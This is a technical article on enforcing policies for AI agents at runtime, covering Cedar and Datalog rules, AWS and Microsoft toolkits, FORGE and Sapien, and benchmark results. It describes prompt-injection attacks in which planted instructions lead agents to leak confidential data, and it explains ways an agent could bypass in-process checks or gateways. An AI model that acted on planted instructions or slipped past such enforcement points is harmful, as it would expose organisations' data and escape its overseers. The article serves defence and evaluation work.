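AWS's gateway can prevent some attempts altogether. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway omits any that the rules would block regardless of the arguments.

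### Where to place the enforcement point

An enforcement point can run in the agent's process, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the system that carries out the action. Its position determines which facts a rule can use and which actions can bypass the enforcement point.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package, normally runs in the agent's own process. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes it as middleware, meaning code that the agent's software runs around each tool call, with no separate program to operate. The check can use anything the agent's software holds, including the conversation so far, and needs no network connection. But the engine and the agent share a process, according to the project's own description, copied in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* (2026). An agent that can run code there could in principle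 change the rules or call a tool without going through the check. The project recommends putting each agent in a separate container, which protects other systems from the agent but leaves the engine in the same container as the agent it checks. The toolkit also can't check agents whose developers never installed it.

AWS places the check at a gateway instead, because checks inside each tool's code are hard to audit when scattered across many services. A gateway gives the security team one place to write and inspect the rules. It can't check actions that don't pass through it, such as a command run on the agent's own machine. It also has less context than the agent's process, because by default it receives the tool call and a token, but not the conversation that led to the call.

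The target system, such as a database or a payment service, can check all callers, including human staff and agents that bypass the gateway. It also holds the authoritative records, so a payment service can look up the $45 price of order 12345 and refuse to refund more. However, it usually has no information about the agent's task or the other data the agent has read, and it protects only itself.

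Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes an access-control gap in a demonstration agent for a bank. Access to sensitive customers' data required verified authorisation, and the deposit service enforced this with a well-tested check on its server. The loan, brokerage and client-record services were added later and never called that check. The check's code was correct, so tests of the deposit service alone would not have revealed the gap.

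These placements work well together. In the refund example, the gateway could enforce the $500 limit for all agents, while the payment service compares each refund with the original price.

### When rules conflict, match nothing or fail

A real rule set contains many rules, and several may match the same request. Cedar has two kinds, permit and forbid. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on stand for "this permit rule matches" and *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on for "this forbid rule matches", then

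allow = (*P*₁ ∨ *P*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …)

The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. It refuses a request that matches no rules, which is known as *default deny*. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

Default deny matters most for actions the rule writer didn't anticipate. If the rules omit a legitimate action, the agent is refused and somebody soon complains. Under default allow, a harmful action the rules omit goes through and may leave no trace except a log entry. The sample policy in the toolkit's description allows by default. It blocks "drop", "delete" and "truncate" actions and requires approval for e-mail, but an "update" action that overwrote every customer record would pass. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* has a safer sample, which denies by default and lists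 what the agent may do.

Microsoft also lets the operator choose how to resolve conflicts: any denial wins, any permission wins, the highest-priority rule wins, or the most specific rule wins. Suppose a company-wide rule forbids database exports and a rule for one agent allows them. The engine refuses the agent's export under the first option and allows it under the last. An auditor therefore has to know the setting as well as the rules, whereas Cedar always combines rules the same way.

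*Failing closed* means refusing an action when the check itself breaks down, for example because the engine crashes or a service that supplies a needed fact doesn't answer. A system that fails open allows the action instead. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit fails closed on errors during evaluation. But if a developer installs it and forgets to load any policy files, no error occurs, and the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard shows the status "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies by default, and a command that reports which policies are loaded.

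If a policy engine fails closed, an outage halts every action it governs. A refund would be delayed, but failing to alert a doctor to a dangerous test result could do more harm than sending an unauthorised message. An operator may therefore reasonably choose to fail closed for some actions and not for others.

AWS lets customers run a policy engine in enforcing mode or in log-only mode, which records each decision without acting on it. An operator can run a new rule in log-only mode for a week and count how many legitimate actions it would have refused. The count is only an estimate, because a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next. A log-only engine does not enforce rules at runtime, however complete its records. Neither does the option Siddique calls "soft-block", which lets the action proceed but lowers the agent's trust score and sends an alert.

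### The Utah treatment list as a Cedar rule

In Utah's acne pilot, the system may select only pre-approved treatments, and only for adults. A gateway in front of the prescribing tool could enforce these limits with two rules. In these rules, the user is the patient, and the names of the tool, the treatments and the `adult` claim are placeholders.

```
// Permit a prescription if the treatment is on the approved list.
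permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Pharmacy__issue_prescription",
  resource
)
when {
  ["treatment_a", "treatment_b", "treatment_c"]
    .contains(context.input.treatment)
};

// Forbid it unless the patient's token confirms an adult.
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Pharmacy__issue_prescription",
  resource
)
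unless {
  principal.hasTag("adult") &&
  principal.getTag("adult") == "yes"
};
```

Two requests from adult patients produce different results:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the tool call | `treatment_b` | `treatment_x` |
| `adult` claim in the token | yes | yes |
| Does the permit rule match? | Yes | No |
| Does the forbid rule match? | No | No |
| Decision | Allow | Deny by default |

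If the token in the first request had no `adult` claim, both rules would match and the forbid rule would win.

The `hasTag` line is necessary because Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation produces an error, and reading a missing claim is an error. Without that line, a missing claim would disable the forbid rule, and the permit rule alone would let the prescription through. AWS validates each rule against a schema of the available tools and their parameters before the rule goes into use, which catches many mistakes of this sort.

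The rules test the name of the treatment and nothing else about it. An approved cream at the wrong strength would pass unless the tool call had a separate field for strength and a rule tested it. A misspelt name would cause a refusal, even if the patient should have the drug.

A policy engine can also enforce the twelve-month term. AWS's early documentation listed date comparisons as unsupported, but its later article on Cedar includes a rule that refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order. The right date is harder to find. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy agreement, the term starts when the company makes the system available to customers and notifies the office in writing, so somebody has to confirm both events and enter the date by hand.

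### Why Cedar has no loops or side effects

AWS designed Cedar without loops or operations that store or change data, so it can express less than an ordinary programming language. One reason is that a program with loops may never finish, and an agent cannot wait indefinitely for a decision. The other is that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, so nobody could build a tool that reliably checks rules written in a language like Python. A Cedar rule is a finite condition on one request. Evaluation always ends, and in common cases the time grows in proportion to the size of the input.

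Cedar bans side effects, so evaluating a rule doesn't change any data. If one rule could add to a counter that another rule reads, the decision would depend on which ran first. Without side effects, the same request and the same rules always give the same decision, which makes Cedar a deterministic check.

The tradeoff is a less expressive language. A Cedar rule cannot itself count how many refunds an agent has issued today. Cedar also has no regular expressions, the usual notation for complex text patterns, and offers only simple wildcards.

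Open Policy Agent (OPA), an older open-source policy engine, uses a language called Rego. To help with complicated rules, Rego can search deeply nested data, return a detailed result instead of a bare yes or no, and contact another server during evaluation. But when a decision depends on a server's answer, nobody can prove the outcome from the rule's text. Policy writers also have to write default deny into the policy themselves.

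### What analysis of a rule set can prove

Because Cedar rules are finite conditions, a solver can search them for errors, much as Vernie and Grabmair's solver searched translations of EU law for disagreements. AWS's tool covers all possible requests this way, where ordinary testing covers only the ones somebody thought to try. It can find several kinds of mistake:

- A rule that can never match. One AWS example permits refunds for customers whose tier is "Gold" and "Platinum" at once, where the author meant "or".
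- A rule that permits too much. Another example allows bulk discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.
- Rules that conflict. If one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500, the permit rule has no effect.
- A redundant rule. A permit for refunds below $100 adds nothing if the same users already have a permit for refunds below $500.

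The same method shows what a change to the rules will do. In AWS's example, a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited editions. The new version applies the exception only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Let *q* be the number of items and *L* mean that the order includes a limited edition:

old = (*q* ≥ 50) ∧ ¬*L*

new = (*q* ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)

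The analysis searches for a request that the new rule allows and the old one refused. All such requests are limited-edition orders of between 50 and 200 items. Adding a condition made the rule looser, though an editor might have expected it to become stricter. If no such request existed, the search would have proved that the new rule was no more permissive than the old one.

AWS runs this analysis when an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, and rejects the change if it detects an error. It also uses the analysis to correct rules that a language model drafted from an English description. AWS reports that this makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figure.

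The proofs cover only the logic of the rules, although AWS writes of "mathematical certainty" that policies will behave as intended. If somebody puts the wrong cream on the Utah list, the tool may still find no conflicts, redundancy or excess permission. Some of the tool's warnings also need a human decision. A broad permit with a narrower forbid is a normal way to write an exception, but if a forbid cancels a permit completely, only the policy's author knows whether that was deliberate.

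### Amazon's and Microsoft's products

AgentCore Policy became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer stores rules in a policy engine and attaches it to one or more gateways. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer rule language, Dogwood, which customers can use alongside Cedar. Dogwood rules can also refer to earlier actions in the session, or to a score from an outside service such as a prompt-attack detector.

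Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced a broader system of seven packages, including a policy engine, cryptographic identities for agents, a way to shut an agent down and automated compliance reports. The engine accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a simple format for configuration files. Microsoft presents the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks that OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, lists for AI agents. In its document on known limitations, Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, and doesn't check where the agent's documents came from or whether the agent should have them.

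Microsoft later added the Agent Control Specification, a standard way of connecting agents to policy engines. Microsoft argues that OPA and Cedar answer questions about access well but leave open when to ask, which facts to supply and how to carry out the answer. Each developer has to settle this separately, often again for each agent framework. The specification defines eight points at which a check can run:

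- when the agent starts and when it shuts down;
- when user input arrives and before the final answer leaves;
- before and after each call to the model;
- before and after each tool call.

At each point, the agent's software sends the policy engine a snapshot of the situation, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals. Classifiers or other services can add their findings. The policy engine then returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, a single configuration file forbids an agent to e-mail outside recipients and produces the same refusal in Python and JavaScript programs.

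The specification carries no information over from one check to the next, so the snapshot must contain everything a rule needs. If the agent's software leaves out an earlier approval or a file's sensitivity, a correct rule will produce the wrong verdict. Standardising the format makes such omissions easier to test for, but each agent's developer still has to supply the facts.

### How long a check takes

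Published timings suggest that speed is rarely a reason to leave out a check on a single action. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measured the toolkit in April 2026 on one Windows 11 computer with an Intel Core i7 processor. Everything ran inside one process, without disk or network access, and most tests ran 1,000 times. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* tested a small open-source project's policy engine, which runs as a separate service. Ten clients together sent it 1,000 requests a second for a minute.

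| What the check included | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: governed action, policy rules only | 0.009 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Microsoft: evaluation of 100 rules | 0.019 ms | 0.063 ms |
| Microsoft: rules, trust score, privilege check and tamper-evident log | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms |
| AI Agent Assembly: request to a separate service | 0.144 ms | 0.803 ms |

The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 of every 100 checks finish. Microsoft says a typical language model call takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so even the slower of these checks would add little to an agent's running time. The slowest of AI Agent Assembly's 60,000 requests took about 11 milliseconds.

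Microsoft advertises an overhead of less than 0.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, and its list of limitations describes this as the total for a single agent in a single process. Its benchmark supports that figure only when checking the rules alone. With the log and the other components switched on, the figure is about four times as high, and writing the log accounts for most of the median time. Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction for agents that communicate over a network.

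The tests in the table exclude the time needed to collect facts from elsewhere. The engine has to wait for the database when a rule depends on a customer's record, and a decision that requires human approval may be delayed over a weekend.

### Microsoft's comparison of 26.67 percent with zero

Microsoft has used one experiment to argue that prompts cannot replace enforcement. Its *Securing MCP* reports that an agent with only prompt instructions violated policy in 26.67 percent of adversarial tests. *Benchmark*, also from Microsoft, documents the experiment and reports a corresponding violation rate of 0.00 percent for a permission check called the Agent Control Plane.

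The test set has 60 prompts in four groups of 15: direct requests for something harmful, such as deleting a database table; jailbreaks and injected instructions; false claims of authority, for example from a supposed chief technology officer; and legitimate requests. The prompt-only agent let through 12 of the 45 harmful requests (26.67 percent), and neither system refused a legitimate one.

The prompt-only result probably doesn't come from running a language model. The documentation states that the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". The baseline took an average of 0.02 milliseconds per request, the same as the permission check and at least 10,000 times faster than Microsoft's own estimate for a model call. The documentation also says the baseline catches about 80 percent of direct violations and only about 30 percent of jailbreaks. At those rates it would miss 13 or 14 requests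 in the first two groups alone, but it missed only 12 in total. The result therefore seems to reflect assumptions built into the simulation, although those assumptions don't quite match it.

The figure of zero follows almost entirely from the design. The agent under the Agent Control Plane could run only SELECT queries, which read from a database, and could open files in only one folder. The harmful requests called for actions the agent had no permission to take, such as deleting data or running system commands, while the legitimate requests called for reading. The permission rule therefore separated the two groups before the test began, which also explains why there were no needless refusals.

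Siddique gives essentially this explanation in *The Agent Control Plane*. The check doesn't read the prompt, so no wording can get a forbidden action past it, provided the check has no bugs and covers every route to the database. This protection extends to prompts nobody has written yet, but it follows from the rule itself, so running 45 prompts adds little evidence for it. The test doesn't measure harm within the agent's permissions, such as a SELECT query that reads every employee's salary. It also leaves out the harder case of an agent that needs to change data to do its job, where a rule has to separate proper changes from improper ones. Siddique's article says there were 50 adversarial prompts, but 26.7 percent of 50 is not a whole number, so 45 is probably right. By June 2026 the toolkit's description no longer cited the comparison and relied instead on outside research about attacks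 on models.

Microsoft's later test on the demonstration bank agent is better evidence, because it ran a working agent and recorded its tool calls. On 72 prompts, the agent wrongly gave access to sensitive customers' data or services in 8 percent of cases without extra protection, in 6 percent with a defensive prompt and in none with a Rego rule. If the percentages refer to all 72 prompts, there were six, four and zero violations, and the difference between the defensive prompt and the rule could easily be due to chance. The rule's design is again more informative than the count. The rule blocks any read of a record marked as high-net-worth, VIP or restricted, and directs the user to a separate review portal.

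That rule runs after the tool has fetched the record and before the model receives it, because the risk marking is in the record. This works for reading data, but a payment would already have gone through by the time the rule ran. The rule also treats a record with no marking as "standard" and lets it pass. It closed the gap between the bank's existing services, but a new service that failed to mark its records would reopen it.

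Neither experiment covers harm from a combination of individually permitted steps. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that the toolkit judged each tool call separately and could not yet detect such combinations.

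## Rules that depend on what the system did before

Suppose a company uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers. The agent has permission to read the customer database and permission to send e-mail outside the company, because its work requires both. A policy engine that judges each request separately allows both steps in either order, although only one order can leak data:

| Order of steps | Read | E-mail | Can the e-mail contain customer data? |
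|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail, then read | Allow | Allow | No |
| Read, then e-mail | Allow | Allow | Yes |

The company could withdraw one of the permissions, but then the agent could not do its job. The company instead needs a *history-dependent rule*, whose verdict on an action depends on what the system did or read earlier. A filter on the e-mail's text is only a partial substitute. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such a filter can detect a social security number but cannot detect that the agent wrote the message after reading restricted deal data.

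*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) defines the general problem as a workflow in which every step satisfies the policy applied to it but the workflow as a whole violates a policy. Leaks are one example. Another is exceeding a limit on a running total, as when an agent splits a $700 refund in two so that each part stays under a $500 limit. Even a check on the total can fail if it runs too early, for instance before an agent adds delivery charges to an order.

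An engine with no memory can still apply a rule that depends on earlier actions if other software supplies the history with each request. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* describes one such policy written in both Python and Rego. The two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 generated records of agent runs, which shows that they encode the same policy, though not that the policy is right. Deciding which parts of the history to keep is the harder design problem.

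### Scoring an action by its path

The function that Kaptein and colleagues propose scores an action against one policy, using the agent's path and the organisation's shared state, meaning relevant facts about other agents. An organisation usually has many policies, so the engine combines the resulting probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Two of the paper's sample policies show how this works. A data policy divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data read so far by the top of the scale if the agent proposes to send something outside, and otherwise returns 0. A length policy rises in a straight line with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. Suppose the customer database has sensitivity 2 on a scale up to 5, and the agent has taken 20 of a permitted 100 steps. For an e-mail to a supplier, the scores are:

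after reading the database: *v* = 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.2) = 0.52

without reading it: *v* = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.2) = 0.20

The organisation sets thresholds at which the engine lets an action pass, pauses it for a hint or a human decision, or blocks it and ends the task. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, the engine would block the first e-mail but not the second. The same formula handles mild concerns and strict bans, because a ban returns 1, which makes *v* equal to 1 whatever the other policies return. *SARC* (2026), which proposes a related architecture, suggests sorting policies by the kind of decision they produce, so that hard limits, soft limits and escalations run at different points.

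### The assumption of independence

The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, but policies often depend on the same facts. With scores of 0.4 and 0.2, the true probability is 0.4 if the second violation happens only when the first does, and 0.6 if the two never happen together. The formula gives 0.52 either way. The possible error grows with the number of policies. For ten policies that each return 0.05, the formula gives 0.40, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50. Kaptein and colleagues write that adding policies doesn't artificially raise the score, but they also list as an open problem that many low scores together could block an action that no single policy would block.

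*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the decision depends on whether the events are independent. An agent uses a tool to remove sensitive passages from file A, joins the result to file B and sends both to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the tool fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2.

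- If these facts are independent, A leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the whole message is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.
- In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, and never when B is. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

A company that blocks at 30 percent would let the message through on the first calculation and stop it on the second. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the risk that holds however the facts are related. On short command-line tasks, a monitor that treated the facts as independent stopped only 60 to 70 percent of the actions whose worst-case risk was over the threshold. Their monitor stopped all of them and took about 0.2 seconds on average. But they drew the input probabilities at random and graded both monitors against the worst case, so the test shows which monitor is more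 cautious but gives little evidence of how often real data would leak.

A monitor that assumes independence can also block too much. When the researchers specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, only 61 percent of that monitor's blocks were justified at the strictest threshold. The researchers' own method can also block too much on long paths, because the upper limit can drift towards 1, which would make the monitor stop almost everything.

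A more basic problem is that the scores may not be probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation by Kyvvu, a company where two of them work, that treats the scores as measures of severity. A sensitivity of 2 out of 5 doesn't mean a 40 percent chance of a violation. Converting the scores to probabilities would require many past runs labelled with whether a violation occurred. The paper has no such data and reports no experiments. For now, *v* is better suited to ranking actions than to estimating how often they break rules.

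### The state vector and the risk budget

An agent's path can run to thousands of steps, so rereading all of it before every action would be slow. The engine instead keeps a *state vector*, a few values that it updates after each step:

| Completed step | Highest sensitivity read | Approval recorded | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list | 0 | No | 1 |
| Read the customer database | 2 | No | 2 |
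| Search the web | 2 | No | 3 |

The engine needs only the last row to judge the next e-mail, as long as the rules use only the values in that row. The paper says a vector of this kind is enough for all its sample policies. But the vector doesn't record which data went into the e-mail, so a two-line thank-you note gets the same score as a message with the customer list attached.

The framework also sets a *risk budget*, *B*, for all of an organisation's agents together. The engine should get as much useful work done as it can while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below *B*. With *B* = 0.1, for example, 200 tasks with a score of 0.0005 each would use up the whole budget. The scores can be added this way even if the tasks aren't independent. Without the requirement to get work done, an engine could meet any budget by blocking everything.

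As written, the budget can miss what an agent did earlier in a task. It counts each task by its score at the last step, but the sample data policy returns 0 for any step that sends nothing outside. If an agent e-mails customer data at step 4 and saves a harmless note at step 5, the data policy adds nothing to the final score. An implementation would have to carry the earlier score forward. The framework also doesn't specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

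### FORGE's event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that keeps a fuller history. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in an *event graph* and draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced.

A FORGE case study on a coding agent shows why the arrows matter. The agent may publish code only after a security scan. A state vector could record "scan passed", but the entry would remain if the agent then changed the code. FORGE's rule requires every edit to have an arrow leading to a later scan that passed, so a scan made before the edit doesn't count. Another rule adds up the lines changed since the last scan and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000.

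The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which a program derives new facts from known ones. It allows recursion, meaning that a rule can refer to itself, so a short rule can follow a chain of influence of any length. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document (event v3) contains planted instructions. The agent then reads a confidential internal file (v5) and proposes an e-mail to an outside address (v6). With `:-` read as "if" and the comma as "and", the policy is:

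```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

Before the e-mail leaves, FORGE holds it and supplies five facts: v3 is untrusted input, v5 is sensitive input, v6 is an external send, and v6 depends on both v3 and v5. The engine then derives the refusal:

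| Derived fact | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Tainted(v3)` | Line 1 | The supplier's document is untrusted |
| `Tainted(v6)` | Line 2 | The e-mail depends on that document |
| `HasSecret(v5)` | Line 3 | The internal file is sensitive |
| `HasSecret(v6)` | Line 4 | The e-mail depends on that file |
| `Deny(v6)` | Line 5 | The e-mail goes outside, is tainted and has a secret |

FORGE blocks the e-mail and sends the agent an explanation. The policy is designed to stop manipulation by outsiders, so it would not stop an agent that read only the internal file and e-mailed it to a supplier by mistake. To prevent such mistakes, the company with the customer database would have to remove `Tainted(x)` from the last line, but the policy would then also block more legitimate e-mail.

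The graph can also show dependencies that do not exist, because FORGE cannot observe which parts of the input a model used and so treats each output as dependent on all of it. For a single agent in one long conversation, the thank-you note again counts as carrying the secret. The graph is more precise when several agents have separate inputs, or when a rule traces individual arguments. For one of their tests, Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules that trace arguments. These rules allow a payment after the agent has read untrusted material, provided the user asked for a payment and the account number came from the user or a trusted record.

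FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, but only if FORGE intercepts every governed action and the recorded facts are accurate. An agent that writes directly to a network connection, for example, bypasses FORGE.

### What FORGE prevented and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues ran most of their tests with and without FORGE:

| Test | Trials per version | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
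|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document with planted instructions | 5 | Leaks | 5 | 0 |
| Drug-safety research by several agents | 15 | Unauthorised queries | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer service | 600 | Task success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service | 1,368 | Task success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo, under attack | 4,745 | Attack success | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 485 | Task success | 83.7% | 62.5% |

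The customer-service tests used τ²-Bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Three models each made four attempts at 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Many of the rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Under the retail policy, for instance, an agent must look up an order before changing it and may not modify the order again after changing its items.

Blocking actions made agents more successful, probably because an agent that is told why an action was refused can still correct itself, whereas one that has wrongly cancelled a booking has failed the task. The airline test results fit this explanation. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in those 33 rose from 39 to 70 percent, while success in the other 117 stayed at 85 percent. The effect varied by model, with GPT-5.2 improving from 63.0 to 77.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro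 falling from 82.5 to 81.0. The overall gain in retail, about one percentage point, could easily be due to chance.

Task success is an imperfect measure of compliance because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still received full marks.

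AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in e-mails, files or web pages can divert an agent from the user's task. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and both versions repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The remaining 0.9 percent overstates the harm, because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts a forbidden action. In 33 of the 43 attacks counted as successful, FORGE had blocked every such action. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

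The price was high, since about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that the agent had been able to complete now failed. Rules about where an argument came from can easily stop honest work, such as paying a bill whose account number appears only on the bill. The same benchmark shows how two other defences compare, all with the repeated request:

| Defence | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack |
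|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, tracing individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, labelling the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The list of tools, which ignores history, removed most of the successful attacks with half the loss of success on ordinary tasks. Whether the further reduction in attacks is worth losing another 11 points of task success depends on what the agent can damage. The last row shows FIDES, an existing policy that refuses any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. It reduced task success far more and gave little or no extra protection.

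With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision time was 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. In customer service, average running time rose by less than 7 percent. On AgentDojo, it rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, or 30 percent, although the median rose by about 6 percent. In the document test, the policy shown above more than doubled the time, from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds. Part of the extra time comes from the model working out what to do after a refusal.

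History-dependent rules are also hard to test before use. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times, and revised each version until its decisions on recorded runs matched the model's own reading of the policy. One version then failed all five trials of a new task because it blocked a legitimate cancellation. The recorded runs had contained only three cancellations, all improper, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed the check.

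### Rules generated for a single task

FORGE applies the same policy to every request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The policy sets out permitted sequences of tool calls. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list last week's transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list. Sapien tracks the agent's position in the sequence and refuses any call that doesn't fit.

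Across four recent models, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The policy ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, it ruled out 65 percent of 212 attacks, compared with 32 percent for the list. Sapien appears to reduce task completion much less than FORGE does, but the two papers used different models and rules.

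Sapien's policy expresses what the user asked for, and Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien doesn't judge the request itself. If an employee asks the agent to send customer data to a supplier, Sapien will write a policy that permits it. To enforce its own conditions, an organisation therefore still needs a fixed policy that users cannot change.

### Duties that follow from a permitted action

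History can also matter after an action, because permission often comes with a duty. A company may let an agent install software on condition that somebody tells the chief information security officer. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use a policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of what one may and must do. It has four kinds of rule:

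- a *permission* allows an action;
- a *prohibition* forbids one;
- an *obligation* requires a later action;
- a *dispensation* waives an obligation.

In the software example, the engine allows the installation, attaches the duty to notify the officer and records a deadline. If the deadline passes, it alerts someone. The engine always issues the duty, but it can't make the agent carry it out. An operator who wants stronger enforcement can make the duty a condition of the next action by refusing further installations until a record of the notification exists. Joshi and colleagues regard this kind of separate check as a workaround in languages such as Rego and Cedar, which have no built-in obligations.

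Their language can also give one rule priority over another. In a payments example, a prohibition stops an agent from making high-value payments, a permission with higher priority allows them if the treasury has approved, and an obligation requires a report to the US financial crime authority. A dispensation waives the report for exempt customers. The encoding is only an illustration, and a bank could not use it as it stands, because US law requires this report for cash transactions above $10,000, while the code requires it for every payment that the treasury has approved.

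Joshi and colleagues overstate how much of this is beyond existing engines. They say a flat list of rules cannot express a ban on exporting regulated data that exempts agents holding a credential from a named authority. A Cedar rule that forbids the export unless the credential is present would reach the same decision. Obligations and waivers are the more substantial addition. The evidence so far is a prototype that decides in under 10 milliseconds and simulates credential checks. The paper does not test whether agents fulfil their obligations.

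### Rules across several agents

Some rules apply to the combined actions of several agents. Banks, for example, use *information barriers* to keep staff who trade shares from learning what colleagues know about unannounced deals. Kaptein and colleagues describe an advisory agent that reads a confidential deal file and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. In their sample policy, the engine records in the shared state that the advisory agent has read data from one side of the barrier. It then returns a score of 1 for any action by that agent that involves the other side.

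In this simple case, the advisory agent's own path would be enough, since it contains the deal file and the proposed delegation. The shared state becomes necessary when there is a third agent. Suppose the advisory agent sends a summary to a research agent, which later contacts the trading agent. The research agent's path contains only another agent's summary. It would look the same if the summary came from public news, so a check limited to that path must give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) states the general result that no check confined to one agent's information can reliably detect violations of this kind. The engine therefore has to pass the barrier tag along with the summary.

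FORGE does this through its graph, whose arrows run from one agent to another. It can also keep a permission from spreading. In the drug-safety test, each agent that queried a US government database needed its own approval, and FORGE did not accept approval from another session. It blocked 40 queries. The agents then obtained approval and tried again, and all 15 trials still reached the right answer. Joshi and colleagues apply their rules to messages between agents as well as to tool calls.

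A shared memory can carry information between people without any message. Palumbo and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a personal assistant that talks to several people but keeps one memory. If the owner mentions a health problem in private, the assistant could reveal it when a manager asks about a meeting. The researchers split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and allowed only four of the twelve possible directions in which one agent could question another.

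Rules that depend on shared state can fail when agents act at the same time. Suppose a shop limits refunds to $1,000 a day and has paid out $600 today. Two agents each propose a $300 refund at the same moment. Both checks read a total of $600 and allow the refunds, which brings the day's total to $1,200. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that shared memory raises known problems of distributed computing, such as keeping copies consistent and events in order. The usual remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation, so the second agent has to wait for the first.

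Waiting slows agents down, and designers differ on when to require it. Kyvvu's shared state is *eventually consistent*, meaning an update may take a moment to reach every check. Kaptein and colleagues accept that Kyvvu may miss violations when many agents act at once, and suggest stricter coordination for the most sensitive barriers. FORGE delays each decision until its copy of the graph includes everything that led to the action. It can still miss events if one operation starts several tasks at once and FORGE has not yet recorded their messages.

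When one agent delegates work to another, designers must also decide how much of the second agent's history should count against the first. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier tags, but leave open which agent's risk budget a violation should count against. Their framework covers only delegation within one organisation. If a company's agent delegates work to a supplier's agent, the two companies would have to agree on what to record, who may read it and who is liable for a mistake.

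## Evidence and human approval as conditions for acting

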